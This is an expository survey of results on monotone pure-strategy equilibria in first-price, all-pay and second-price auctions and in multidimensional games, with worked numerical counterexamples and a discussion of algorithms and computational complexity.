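Two of these cases have short proofs. In a first-price auction with independent private values, let P(a) be the probability that a bid of a wins. It doesn't depend on the bidder's own value t, because values are independent. The interim payoff is V(t − a)P(a), and for bids below t that have a chance of winning, its logarithm is

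ln V(t − a) + ln P(a)

The second term doesn't involve t, so the cross derivative of the log payoff in a and t is minus the second derivative of ln V. If ln V is concave, this cross derivative is nonnegative, so the payoff is log-supermodular and single crossing holds. Including bids above t doesn't change this, because they never make money and raising them never helps. The argument works for any strategies the opponents use. It also covers the risk-loving bidder with utility z², because ln(z²) = 2 ln z is concave.

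In an all-pay auction, such as a lobbying contest, losers pay their bids too. The interim payoff is

[V(t − a) − V(−a)]P(a) + V(−a)

For a′ > a, the derivative with respect to t of the gain from the higher bid is

V′(t − a′)P(a′) − V′(t − a)P(a)

The higher bid wins at least as often, so P(a′) ≥ P(a). It also leaves the winner with less money. A risk-neutral or risk-averse bidder values an extra unit of money at least as much when they have less, so V′(t − a′) ≥ V′(t − a). The gain from bidding a′ instead of a therefore never falls as t rises, so the payoff has increasing differences. If the bidder is risk-loving, the second inequality is reversed and the gain can fall.

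Correlation makes the problem harder. In a first-price auction with affiliated private values, the probability of winning depends on both the bid and the type, but it is log-supermodular in the two, so its product with V(t − a) is too. This step fails when several units are for sale, so the table requires independence there. With two bidders and general affiliated values, the rival's type summarises everything the bidder doesn't know, and with conditionally independent common values, the value of the object does. In both cases, the reasoning behind Theorem 5 applies to that single unknown.

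Athey had no such summary for more than two asymmetric bidders with affiliated, interdependent values, and Theorem 7 leaves this case open. Reny and Zamir (2003) later proved that monotone equilibria also exist in this case, using a weaker condition than the SCC.

### Affiliated types with gaps in their density

A2 requires every combination of types to be possible, and the SCC can fail without it. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two bidders who can bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2 but never bid above their values. With probability 1/2, both values are uniform between 1/4 and 3/8. Otherwise, bidder 1's value is uniform between 3/8 and 1/2, and bidder 2's is uniform between 7/8 and 1. The values are affiliated.

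Suppose bidder 2 bids 1/4 for values between 1/4 and 7/8, and 1/2 for higher ones. If bidder 1 has a value of 5/16, bidder 2 is sure to bid 1/4. Bidding 1/4 earns bidder 1 half of 1/16, while bidding 0 earns nothing, so bidder 1 strictly prefers 1/4. If bidder 1 has a value of 7/16, bidder 2 is sure to bid 1/2. Bidder 1 then loses with either 0 or 1/4 and is indifferent between them. The strict preference for the higher bid disappears as bidder 1's type rises, which violates the strict half of single crossing.

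The weak half of the single crossing condition still holds for affiliated private values, so a monotone best response exists. But Athey's proof that the optimal lists of jump points form a convex set uses both halves. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues repair the proof for densities that are constant on each of finitely many boxes, such as de Castro's grid distributions.

The difficult case is a range of values for which one optimal strategy makes a low bid b, another makes a high bid b′, and their average makes a bid in between. Within a box, the probabilities of winning P(b) and P(b′) don't vary with the bidder's value v, so

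(v − b)P(b) = (v − b′)P(b′)

for a whole interval of values v. As functions of v, the two sides are straight lines that reach zero at different points. They can coincide on an interval only if both probabilities are zero. In that case neither bid ever wins, and neither does the bid in between, so it is equally good. The optimal lists therefore still form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives a monotone equilibrium.

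This result also implies that auctions with discrete affiliated values have a mixed equilibrium in which a bidder never bids less with a higher value than with a lower one. The proof spreads each value over a short interval, as in the same group's earlier work on independent values, and then takes a limit. Athey's theorem would not have been enough, because the construction leaves gaps between the intervals, and filling them with a small amount of density would destroy affiliation.

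Under general correlation, even a monotone mixed equilibrium may not exist. Suppose the two bidders' values are (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) or (1, 0) with equal probability, and bids are multiples of 1/10. A bidder with value 1 knows that the rival has value 0 and bids 0, so the best bid is 1/10. In a monotone equilibrium, a bidder with value 1/2 could therefore bid only 0 or 1/10. That bidder knows that the rival also has value 1/2 and faces the same limit, so 1/10 is better than 0. But if both bid 1/10, each earns 0.2 and could earn 0.3 by bidding 2/10. The auction has a non-monotone pure equilibrium, in which bidders with value 1/2 bid 4/10 and bidders with value 1 bid 1/10.

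### Computing an equilibrium

Athey's existence proof also suggests computing equilibria numerically on successively finer grids. Earlier methods for asymmetric first-price auctions solved a system of differential equations, and *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes the solutions as unstable near the boundary. On a grid, a player's best list of jump points is easy to compute, but finding lists that are best responses to each other is hard.

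The simplest approach is to start from any lists Xᵏ and repeatedly replace them with the best responses Γ(Xᵏ). Athey reports that this does not appear to converge. A possible reason, seen in the uniform auction, is that neighbouring bids on a fine grid win with almost the same probability, so a tiny change in those probabilities can greatly change the value at which a bidder is indifferent between the bids. With steps of 1/100 and a value near 1/2, moving one of the rival's jump points by 0.001 moves the neighbouring jump points of the best response by about 0.006, so repeated best responses can magnify a small error.

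Damping helps because it moves only part of the way towards the best response:

Xᵏ⁺¹ = λΓ(Xᵏ) + (1 − λ)Xᵏ

where λ is between 0 and 1. Athey solved a number of examples with this method or with quasi-Newton methods, which use estimates of how the best responses change with the lists. These estimates are cheap to compute, because moving one jump point affects only three of the jump points in each opponent's best response.

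Simple iteration can work well when bids are continuous. *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) applies it to the auction with two bidders and uniform values. Against a rival who bids a fraction m of their value, a bidder's best response is to bid half their own value, as long as that bid is at most m. The iteration reaches the equilibrium in one or two rounds from starting strategies of this form.

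### How hard the problem is

None of these methods is guaranteed to find an equilibrium quickly. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, proved that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when bids are discrete and bidders may hold different beliefs about the same rival. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. Its hardest members are called PPAD-complete, and no known algorithm solves them in time polynomial in the size of the problem. A later hardness result, in the line of work that includes *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules* (2023), drops the conflicting beliefs but needs an unusual tie-breaking rule.

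In a 2025 paper on correlated priors, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that when values are discrete and correlated, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The same is true for approximate equilibria if the allowed error is small enough.

The proof turns a logical formula into an auction. Bidders have values of 0, 23/64 or 1. Bids of 0, 1/7 and 2/7 at these values represent "false", and bids of 0, 2/7 and 3/7 represent "true". Some bidders represent the variables, and others act as logical operators whose best responses depend on the bidders that represent their inputs. A bidder may be the output of one operator and an input to the next, so each later layer of the formula gets a much smaller probability, which makes the bidder respond almost entirely to the earlier layer. The final bidders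 play an auction that has a pure equilibrium only if the formula is true, so a pure equilibrium exists exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true.

The paper also gives algorithms for affiliated private values. One of them keeps only a few of the allowed bids and finds the jump points by solving a system of polynomial inequalities. Keeping M bids adds at most 1/M to what a bidder could gain by deviating. For any fixed accuracy, this algorithm is efficient if the bidders are symmetric or their number is fixed, but its running time can grow exponentially as the accuracy improves.

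The other algorithm goes in the opposite direction and treats bids as continuous. For symmetric bidders, Milgrom and Weber's theory then supplies a formula for the equilibrium. With independent values it is

β(v) = v − ∫ G(y)/G(v) dy

where G(y) is the probability that the highest rival value is at most y, and the integral runs from the lowest possible value to v. With two bidders and uniform values, G(y) = y and the formula gives v/2. The algorithm approximates the value at which β reaches each allowed bid and uses it as a jump point. In the uniform auction these jump points are close to the last column of the table above. For independent values with a bounded density, the possible gain from deviating is at most proportional to the number of bidders times the coarseness of the grid. A similar bound holds for affiliated values if their joint density also stays above some positive level.

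In 2026, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for computing an equilibrium with discrete bids and independent values from the same continuous distribution. Its running time grows polynomially in the number of digits of accuracy. The algorithm guesses the equilibrium payoff of a bidder with the highest value, then computes the jump points from the top down, choosing each one to match that payoff. If the guess is wrong, the lowest jump point shows whether it was too high or too low, so the algorithm halves the range of possible payoffs with each guess. In the uniform auction this payoff is already known, so no guess is needed.

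The complexity is still unknown when values are independent but drawn from different distributions. This case includes auctions in which some bidders have merged, which Athey suggested as an application for the numerical methods.

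## First-price auctions in which single crossing fails, and the weaker condition that suffices

Athey's Theorem 7 does not cover first-price auctions with three or more asymmetric bidders whose types are affiliated and whose values depend on one another's types. An auction of drilling rights is an example if some bidders can estimate the amount of oil more accurately than others or extract it more cheaply. Reny and Zamir (2004), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions*, show that the SCC can fail in such auctions but that a monotone equilibrium still exists.

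Their theorem assumes that types are affiliated and have a strictly positive joint density. Gaps in the density can cause a separate failure, described above. A bidder's payoff from winning must strictly rise with the bidder's own type and never fall as the others' types rise. The payoff a bidder loses by winning with a higher bid instead of a lower one must never grow as types rise, which holds for risk-neutral or risk-averse bidders. The winner's payment may depend only on the winner's own bid, bidders can stay out at no cost, and each tied bidder is equally likely to win.

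*Under these assumptions, together with some routine ones about continuity and very high bids, the auction has a monotone equilibrium.*

### Bids that lose money

Both of Reny and Zamir's counterexamples to the SCC have three bidders with types between 0 and 1. A type is low if it is at most 1/2 and high otherwise. The types of bidders 1 and 2 are independent and uniform. Bidder 3's type is uniform if bidder 1's type is low, but is high with probability 2/3 if bidder 1's type is high. The types are therefore affiliated.

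If bidder 1's type is low, the four combinations of low and high types for the rivals each have probability 1/4. If bidder 1's type is high, the two combinations in which bidder 3's type is low have probability 1/6 each, and the other two have probability 1/3 each.

In the first example, bidder 1's value for the object is 1, 2, 8 or 9, depending on the rivals' types. Both rivals use strictly increasing strategies, bidding 5 at type 1/2 and 6 at type 1. A bid of 6 therefore always wins, while a bid of 5 wins only if both rivals have low types:

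| Type of bidder 2 | Type of bidder 3 | Value to bidder 1 | Payoff from bidding 5 | Payoff from bidding 6 | Gain from the higher bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| Low | High | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| High | Low | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| High | High | 9 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If bidder 1 has a low type, a bid of 5 earns −4/4 = −1 on average, and a bid of 6 earns (−5 − 4 + 2 + 3)/4 = −1. If bidder 1 has a high type, a bid of 5 earns −4/6 = −2/3, while a bid of 6 earns

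−5/6 − 4/3 + 2/6 + 3/3 = −5/6

The low type is indifferent between the two bids, but the high type strictly prefers the lower one, which violates the SCC.

The last column shows why. When bidder 2's type is low, the gain from the higher bid falls from −1 to −4 as bidder 3's type rises. If bidder 3's type is low, a bid of 5 also wins the nearly worthless object, so bidding 6 costs only 1 more. If bidder 3's type is high, a bid of 5 loses the auction, while a bid of 6 wins it at a loss of 4. Bidder 3's type is more likely to be high when bidder 1's type is high, so a high type for bidder 1 puts more weight on this larger loss.

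Bidder 1's value doesn't depend on bidder 1's own type here, but the theorem requires it to rise with that type. Reny and Zamir note that adding a small multiple of the type to the value meets this requirement, and single crossing still fails.

### Ties at the winning bid

In the second example, the object is worth 336 to bidder 1 if bidder 2's type is high and nothing otherwise. The rivals each bid 0 with a low type and 120 with a high type. Suppose bidder 1 can bid 0, 120 or 167. A bid of 167 always wins, while a bid of 120 ties with any rival whose type is high:

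| Type of bidder 2 | Type of bidder 3 | Chance of winning with 120 | Expected payoff from 120 | Payoff from 167 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1 | −120 | −167 |
| Low | High | 1/2 | −60 | −167 |
| High | Low | 1/2 | 108 | 169 |
| High | High | 1/3 | 72 | 169 |

A bid of 167 earns 1 on average for either type of bidder 1, because bidder 1's type carries no information about bidder 2's. A bid of 0 earns nothing, since it can win only when the object is worthless. A bid of 120 earns the low type (−120 − 60 + 108 + 72)/4 = 0, but it earns the high type

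−120/6 − 60/3 + 108/6 + 72/3 = 2

The best bid therefore falls from 167 to 120 as bidder 1's type rises.

Bidder 3's type doesn't affect the object's value, but it affects how often a bid of 120 wins. A bidder 3 with a high type sometimes takes the object instead of bidder 1, which saves bidder 1 an average of 60 when the object is worthless and costs bidder 1 an average of only 36 when it is valuable. A bidder 1 with a high type thinks bidder 3 is more likely to have a high type too, and so finds the tied bid more attractive.

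### The condition that remains

Reny and Zamir prove that the SCC can fail in no other way under their assumptions. They call what remains the individually rational tieless single crossing condition. A bid is individually rational for a type if its interim payoff is at least zero. The condition concerns any two bids b < b′ and any monotone strategies of the rivals for which neither bid ties for the win with positive probability:

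- If b′ is individually rational for type t and at least as good as b, then b′ is at least as good as b for every higher type.
- If b is individually rational for type t and at least as good as b′, then b is at least as good as b′ for every lower type.

Without the words about individual rationality, these would be the two halves of ordinary single crossing, with the strict half stated in reverse.

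Athey's proof still works with the restriction to individually rational bids, because it uses single crossing only to show that best bids rise with type in the strong set order. That step always compares a type's best bid with another bid, and a best bid earns at least zero because the bidder could have stayed out. The first counterexample doesn't affect the proof, because neither type would choose 5 or 6 if it could stay out.

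Ties need a different remedy, since 167 and 120 in the second example are best replies. Reny and Zamir give the bidders grids that share no serious bid, meaning any bid other than staying out, so no two bidders can tie for the win. For instance, bidder 1 might bid in whole dollars, bidder 2 in whole dollars plus 30 cents, and bidder 3 in whole dollars plus 60 cents.

On these grids, the rivals in the second example might bid 120.30 and 120.60 instead of 120, and 0.30 and 0.60 instead of 0. A bid of 121 now always wins and earns bidder 1 an average of 168 − 121 = 47 with either type. Every lower bid either never wins or wins only when the object is worthless, so the best bid no longer falls.

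Separating the grids removes more ties than necessary. Reny and Zamir remark that for individually rational bids, only a tie at the lower of the two bids can break single crossing. In the second example, that tie is at 120.

### Why the condition holds

Suppose bidder 1 compares bids b < b′ against two rivals who use monotone strategies, and no ties occur. The higher bid wins in four cases: both rivals bid below b, only bidder 2 bids between b and b′, only bidder 3 does, or both do. Each case corresponds to a rectangle of rivals' types. The lower bid wins only in the first case.

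Let u(b) be the payoff from winning with b, which depends on all the types. The gain from bidding b′ instead of b is u(b′) − u(b) in the first rectangle, where both bids win, and u(b′) in the other three, where only b′ wins. If b′ loses, b loses too, and the gain is zero. Single crossing therefore depends only on the average gain when b′ wins.

Milgrom and Weber proved in 1982 that if types are affiliated, the expectation of a nondecreasing function of the types never falls when we raise one known type or the intervals containing the other types. This would imply single crossing if the gain never fell as types rose, but the gain can drop at the edge of the first rectangle, as it does from −1 to −4 in the first example.

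Reny and Zamir extend the theorem to functions that may drop at these edges. The gain must still be nondecreasing inside each rectangle, and its average must not fall from a lower rectangle to a higher one. Let t < t′ be two types of bidder 1. By the original theorem, the average gain in each rectangle is at least as high for t′ as for t. Replacing the gain in each rectangle with its average for t′ gives a step function that never falls as the rivals' types rise. By the original theorem, the expectation of this step function is at least as high for t′ as for t. That expectation equals the expected gain for t′ and is at least the expected gain for t, so the expected gain is also at least as high for t′ as for t.

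It remains to check that the averages are in the right order. For type t′, let R₀ be the first rectangle and R any other. We need

average of u(b′) − u(b) over R₀ ≤ average of u(b′) over R₀ ≤ average of u(b′) over R

The second inequality again follows from Milgrom and Weber's theorem. The first holds if u(b) is at least zero on average over R₀. The lower bid b wins only in R₀, so this condition is equivalent to b being individually rational for t′. In the first example, the bid of 5 has a payoff of −4 in R₀, so the inequality fails.

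The second half of the condition assumes that b is individually rational for the higher type, t′. In the first half, b might lose money for t′, but then b′ is better for t′, because a bid that earns at least zero for t also earns at least zero for t′.

### From separate grids to all bids

Athey's argument now gives a monotone equilibrium on any set of separate grids. Reny and Zamir make the grids finer and use Helly's theorem to find a limit, as Athey does. They also borrow the device of excluding a shrinking fraction of the lowest types from the auction, so that every serious bid wins with positive probability.

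As in Athey's proof, bids that differ on every grid may converge to the same number. The argument against such ties is again that a bidder would rather bid slightly more. With interdependent values, a slightly higher bid is less clearly profitable, because it also wins more often when the object is worth little.

Reny and Zamir show that bidding slightly more to break a tie is profitable when ties are equally likely to go to any tied bidder. The bidder's chance of winning a tie is highest when few rivals have tied, which tends to happen when their types are low and the object is worth less. A slightly higher bid therefore adds wins mostly when more rivals have tied and the object tends to be worth more.

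To make this precise, let λ be the bidder's probability of winning with a bid b, and take all expectations over the cases in which no rival bids more than b. As the rivals' types rise, u(b) never falls and λ never rises. Affiliation then implies the first inequality in

E[u(b)λ] ≤ E[u(b)] E[λ] ≤ E[u(b)]

The second inequality holds if E[u(b)] is at least zero, because λ is at most 1. The left side is the payoff from the tied bid, and the right side is approximately the payoff from a slightly higher bid. When b is 120, the three terms for the low type in the second example are 0, 28 and 48.

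One bidder may be slightly ahead on every grid and tie only in the limit, so Reny and Zamir do not break limit ties with a coin. They use a substitute rule that gives each bidder the limit of that bidder's winning probabilities on the grids. Since all the strategies are monotone, this probability never rises with the rivals' types, and the same inequalities hold. A bidder whose serious bid ties in the limit would therefore gain by bidding slightly more, unless the substitute rule already makes that bidder certain to win. But the same gain would exist on a fine enough grid, which contradicts equilibrium there. So every tied bidder would have to be certain to win, which is impossible because only one can win. Ties at serious bids therefore have probability zero in the limit, and the limit strategies are an equilibrium.

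The choice of tie-breaking rule matters. Reny and Zamir give an example with two risk-neutral bidders whose types are independent and uniform, and in which each bidder's value is the other's type. Suppose both always bid 1/2 and the rule awards ties to the bidder with the higher value. A bidder of type t then wins only if the rival's type x is above t, and earns

∫ (x − 1/2) dx = t(1 − t)/2

where the integral runs from t to 1. This is positive for every type strictly between 0 and 1. Bidding more than 1/2 would win every time, but the object is worth only 1/2 on average, so the bidder would lose money. Bidding less would earn nothing. The tie therefore survives, because under this rule the bidder's chance of winning rises with the rival's type.

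### Weaker assumptions on payoffs

Reny and Zamir assume that the payoff a winner loses by bidding higher never grows as types rise. This excludes the mildly risk-loving bidders that Athey allows under private values, as well as a bidder who could use the money better when conditions are good.

Quah and Strulovici consider a firm with a fixed budget that bids for a licence and invests the rest. Suppose the budget is 10 and each unit invested returns 1.5 in a poor market and 2 in a good one. If the firm wins with a bid of 2, its net payoff is 8 × 1.5 − 10 = 2 in the poor market and 6 in the good one. If it wins with a bid of 3, the payoffs are 0.5 and 4. The higher bid lowers the firm's payoff by 1.5 in the poor market and 2 in the good one, which violates Reny and Zamir's assumption.

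Quah and Strulovici prove that a monotone equilibrium exists if, roughly, the cost of bidding more falls relative to the payoff from winning. In this example, that cost divided by the payoff from winning with the higher bid falls from 3 to 0.5. Their condition comes from signed-ratio monotonicity and also covers Athey's risk-loving bidders. It requires payoffs to fall as the bid rises, which Reny and Zamir do not assume.

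Prokopovych and Yannelis (2019), in *On monotone approximate and exact equilibria of an asymmetric first-price auction*, study auctions in which a bidder's value need not strictly rise with the bidder's own type. Strictness matters in the limit argument because a bidder gains from breaking a tie, by bidding slightly more, only if the object is worth more than the price on average. If value strictly rises with type, the object's average value can equal the price for at most one type at any given bid. Otherwise, the two could be equal for a whole range of types, none of which would gain from breaking the tie.

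Prokopovych and Yannelis first use tieless single crossing to show that there are monotone approximate equilibria, in which no bidder can gain more than a small amount by changing their bid. They then give two sets of conditions under which the limits of some sequence of these approximate equilibria are exact equilibria.

Resale is another complication because the value of winning then depends partly on what the winner can get from the losers. Zheng (2014), in *Existence of Monotone Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Resale*, proves that a monotone equilibrium still exists for any finite number of asymmetric bidders. The earlier fixed-point methods do not carry over directly, so the proof relies on how the resale terms chosen after the auction respond to changes in the bidding.

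### Whether other equilibria can be non-monotone

An existence theorem does not rule out other equilibria of the same auction in which bids sometimes fall with type. For two bidders with affiliated types, Rodriguez (1997) showed that in any equilibrium whose strategies are made up of rising and falling pieces, the strategies must rise over the range of bids that can win.

McAdams (2007), in *Monotonicity in asymmetric first-price auctions with affiliation*, extends the analysis to many asymmetric, risk-averse bidders with interdependent values. His result depends on how the auction breaks ties. Under a priority rule, which ranks the bidders to settle ties, every mixed equilibrium has the same outcome as some monotone pure-strategy equilibrium.

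Reny and Zamir's second example shows how a ranking can keep a higher type's best bid from falling below a lower type's. If bidder 1 ranks above bidder 2, a bid of 120 is best for both types of bidder 1. It earns each type 48 if bidder 1 also ranks above bidder 3. Otherwise it earns the low type 24 and the high type 16. If bidder 1 ranks below bidder 2, a bid of 120 wins only when the object is worthless, so 167 is best for both types.

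When ties are broken at random, non-monotone equilibria can exist, but McAdams proves that ties occur with positive probability in all of them and with probability zero in every monotone equilibrium. This gives econometricians some justification for assuming monotone strategies when they estimate values from bids, at least in auctions where ties don't occur.

### Second-price auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because the payment depends on a rival's bid, Reny and Zamir's theorem does not apply. Such auctions often have trivial monotone equilibria in which one bidder always bids so high that everyone else stays out. But these equilibria may involve dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Reny and Zamir show that if dominated strategies are ruled out, there may be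 no monotone equilibrium.

Their example has three bidders:

| Bidder | Low type | High type | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Own type plus bidder 2's type |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | Own type |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Own type |

Bidders 1 and 3 either both have low types or both have high types, with equal probability. Bidder 2's type is independent of theirs and is low with probability between 2/3 and 1, say 3/4. Bidders 2 and 3 have private values, so their only undominated strategy is to bid their value.

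If bidder 1's type is 1, bidder 3 bids 0. The object is then worth 1 to bidder 1 when bidder 2 bids 0, and 5 when bidder 2 bids 4. Winning therefore earns bidder 1 a profit of 1 in either case, so bidder 1 wants to win every time and must bid above 4 to do so.

If bidder 1's type is 2, bidder 3 bids 3. A bid above 4 now wins an object worth 2 at a price of 3 with probability 3/4, and an object worth 6 at a price of 4 with probability 1/4. The expected payoff is −3/4 + 2/4 = −1/4. A bid between 3 and 4 wins only when the object is worth 2 and also loses money, so bidder 1 must bid less than 3. Bidder 1's bid falls from above 4 to below 3 as the type rises, because a higher type comes with a higher price. Reny and Zamir report that a smoothed version of the example satisfies all their assumptions about types and payoffs, so perfect correlation and discrete types are not essential.

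### Types with more than one dimension

Reny and Zamir's other negative example is a first-price auction with private values and three bidders. All three observe Y, bidder 1 also observes X, and bidders 2 and 3 also observe Z. These variables are independent. X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is uniform on the union of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3]. The object is worth 6X to bidder 1. To bidders 2 and 3, it is worth 7 if Y = 1 and Z is at least 2, and otherwise it is worth Z. Leaks could produce this pattern of information, for instance if bidders 1 and 3 each found out what bidder 2 knew about Y, and bidder 2 found out what bidder 3 knew about Z.

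Bidders 2 and 3 know that they have the same value, so competition between them drives both bids up to it. Suppose X = 1, so that bidder 1 values the object at 6. The bids worth comparing are 1 and 3:

| Y | Rivals' common bid | Payoff from bidding 1 | Payoff from bidding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform on 0 to 1 and 2 to 3 | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| 1 | Uniform on 0 to 1, or 7, with equal probability | 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |

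When Y rises from 0 to 1, bidder 1's best bid falls from 3 to 1. Competing with the stronger half of the rivals' possible values is no longer profitable, because 6 is not enough to beat a bid of 7. Apart from bids that never win, this equilibrium is unique, so the auction has no monotone equilibrium.

All the observations are affiliated, and the rivals' bids never fall as Y or Z rises, but the bids are not affiliated with Y. When Y is 0, the rivals are as likely to bid between 2 and 3 as between 0 and 1. When Y is 1, they never bid between 2 and 3, although they still bid between 0 and 1 half the time. Affiliation could not fail this way with one-dimensional types, because monotone strategies would preserve it.

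The example violates the theorem's assumptions on the distribution because some observations are discrete and the bidders share others. Reny and Zamir conjecture that nearby examples with a smooth, positive density also lack a monotone equilibrium.

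## McAdams's extension to several dimensions of types and actions

In Athey's theorems, each type and each action is a single number. But a bidder for several units of a good may value each unit differently and bid a separate price for each, and a firm may choose both its advertising and its output. McAdams (2003), in *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information*, extended the existence theorem to games in which types and actions are vectors.

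### Vectors that cannot be ranked

One vector is at least as high as another if none of its components is lower. The action (4, 3) is higher than (2, 3), but neither (4, 3) nor (2, 5) is higher than the other. A strategy is monotone (McAdams says "isotone") if raising one or more components of the type never lowers any component of the action. This condition does not apply to two types that cannot be ranked, such as a bidder who values the first unit at 8 and the second at 2, and a bidder who values them at 6 and 5.

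Monotonicity therefore predicts less as the number of components grows. If all the components of two types are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the probability that we can rank the types is 1/2 with two components but only 1/512 with ten.

As in the definition of affiliation, the join of two vectors takes the larger number in each component and the meet takes the smaller. The join of (4, 3) and (2, 5) is (4, 5), and their meet is (2, 3). Here, a set of vectors is a lattice if it contains the join and meet of every two of its members. For example, if a bidder may not bid more for the second unit than for the first, the feasible bids form a lattice. The bids (6, 2) and (4, 4) are allowed, and so are their join (6, 4) and meet (4, 2). If a firm can spend at most 6 in total on two kinds of advertising, its feasible actions do not form a lattice, because it can choose (4,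 2) or (2, 4) but can't afford their join, (4, 4).

The strong set order extends to lattices in the same way. A set A is at least as high as a set B if, for any a in A and b in B, the join a ∨ b belongs to A and the meet a ∧ b belongs to B. For example, {(2, 2), (2, 3)} is at least as high as {(1, 2), (1, 3)}, even though we can't rank (2, 2) and (1, 3). But {(2, 2)} is not at least as high as {(1, 3)}, because it doesn't contain their join, (2, 3).

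### Quasisupermodularity

Single crossing compares a higher action with a lower one, so it doesn't determine whether a higher type will prefer (4, 3) or (2, 5). For that we need a condition on how the components of a player's own action fit together. A payoff h is quasisupermodular if, for any two actions a and a′,

- if h(a) ≥ h(a ∧ a′), then h(a ∨ a′) ≥ h(a′)
- if h(a) > h(a ∧ a′), then h(a ∨ a′) > h(a′)

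Moving from a ∧ a′ to a raises some components. Moving from a′ to a ∨ a′ raises the same components by the same amounts, but with the other components at a higher level. If the increase raises the player's payoff when the other components are low, it must also do so when they are high.

Suppose a firm's profits are:

| | Low advertising | High advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Low output | 4 | 3 |
| High output | 5 | 3.5 |

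Raising output increases profit at either level of advertising, so profit is quasisupermodular. It isn't supermodular, because the gain from raising output falls from 1 to 0.5 as advertising rises. If the last entry were 2 instead of 3.5, raising output would increase profit only when advertising is low, and profit wouldn't be quasisupermodular either.

The general form of Milgrom and Shannon's theorem combines quasisupermodularity with single crossing. Let a be a best action for type t and a′ a best action for a higher type t′. Type t weakly prefers a to a ∧ a′, so by quasisupermodularity it weakly prefers a ∨ a′ to a′. By single crossing, t′ also weakly prefers a ∨ a′ to a′, so a ∨ a′ is also best for t′. If a ∧ a′ were not best for t, all these preferences would be strict, which contradicts a′ being best for t′. The set of best actions therefore rises with type in the strong set order.

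The same argument with t′ = t shows that the best actions for any one type form a lattice. When there are finitely many actions, each type has a largest best action, which is the join of all its best actions. Having each type choose its largest best action gives a monotone best response.

### McAdams's theorem

*Suppose each player has a finite lattice of actions and an atomless distribution of types, both of which may have several dimensions. A monotone equilibrium exists if, whenever the opponents use monotone strategies, each player's interim payoff has single crossing in the player's own action and type and is quasisupermodular in the player's own action.*

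With one-dimensional actions, quasisupermodularity holds automatically and the other condition is Athey's SCC. Reny, who later weakened both conditions, notes that McAdams also assumes a joint density that is positive everywhere. The framework also covers infinite action sets if they are closed and bounded lattices and payoffs are continuous in the actions.

Both conditions concern interim payoffs, so we need assumptions that still hold after averaging over the opponents' types. Averaging does not always preserve quasisupermodularity. Suppose the profits in the table arise in one of two equally likely states, and in the other state raising output loses 0.8 whatever the firm spends on advertising. Profit is quasisupermodular in each state, but the average gain from raising output is 0.1 with low advertising and −0.15 with high advertising.

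McAdams gives three sets of assumptions that are sufficient:

- Types are affiliated and the game is supermodular, which extends Athey's Theorem 3 to vectors.
- Types are affiliated and the game is log-supermodular, which extends Theorem 4.
- Types are independent, and each player's payoff is supermodular in the player's own action and has increasing differences in the player's own action and type.

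The assumptions for independent types don't restrict how one player's action affects another's incentives. They require the payoff to be supermodular and have increasing differences for each combination of the opponents' actions. Because types are independent, averaging over those combinations preserves both properties.

### Output and advertising

If firms in Cournot competition choose advertising as well as quantities, the theorem can guarantee a monotone equilibrium when there is one advertising channel. With two channels, a monotone equilibrium may not exist.

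To see this in numbers, suppose two firms have independent unit costs, uniform between 0 and 0.8. A firm with cost c chooses an output q. Let Q be the rival's expected output and r the amount by which advertising raises the price of the firm's own product. The firm's expected profit before it pays for advertising is

q(1 + r − q − Q − c)

A television campaign costs 0.11 and gives r = 0.4. The firm gains more from the campaign if it produces more, and more from raising output if its cost is lower. If we count a lower cost as a higher type, the assumptions for independent types hold, even though each firm wants to produce less when the other produces more.

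Let m = 1 − Q − c. When m + r is positive, the best output is (m + r)/2, which earns (m + r)²/4. Television is therefore profitable when 0.2m + 0.04 is more than 0.11, which means m is above 0.35. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm's expected output is about 0.265, so firms with a cost below 0.385 advertise. Output and advertising both rise as cost falls.

Now add newspaper advertising, which costs 0.03 and gives r = 0.2. Everyone who reads the newspaper also watches television, so a firm that uses both channels still gets only r = 0.4. A firm now prefers the newspaper to no advertising when m is above 0.2, and television to the newspaper when m is above 0.5. Expected output is again about 0.265, and the firms advertise as follows:

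| Unit cost | Television only | Both channels available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.235 | Television | Television |
| 0.235 to 0.385 | Television | Newspaper |
| 0.385 to 0.535 | None | Newspaper |
| Above 0.535 | None | None |

As cost falls, a firm starts to use the newspaper and then stops, so its strategy isn't monotone. Reversing the order of newspaper spending wouldn't make the strategy monotone, because that spending rises and then falls.

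This game has no monotone equilibrium. Because its rival also sells something, a firm produces less than (1.4 − c)/2, which averages 0.5, so Q is below 0.5 in every equilibrium. Firms with costs close to zero then have m above 0.5 and use only television, while some firms with higher costs use the newspaper.

Single crossing still holds here, but quasisupermodularity fails. Adding the newspaper can be profitable for a firm that isn't on television, but never for one that is. If the two channels together raised the price by at least 0.6, they would be complements, and the theorem would apply.

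### Strategies as regions of types

McAdams, like Athey, looks for a fixed point of the best responses. His proof represents a monotone strategy by regions, one for each level of each component of the action. Each region contains the types that play below that level in that component.

With two-dimensional types, such a region lies in the lower left of a square. On any horizontal line across the square, where t₁ varies and t₂ stays fixed, the region runs from the left end to a jump point x(t₂). The jump point never moves right as t₂ rises, because a higher type can't choose a lower level.

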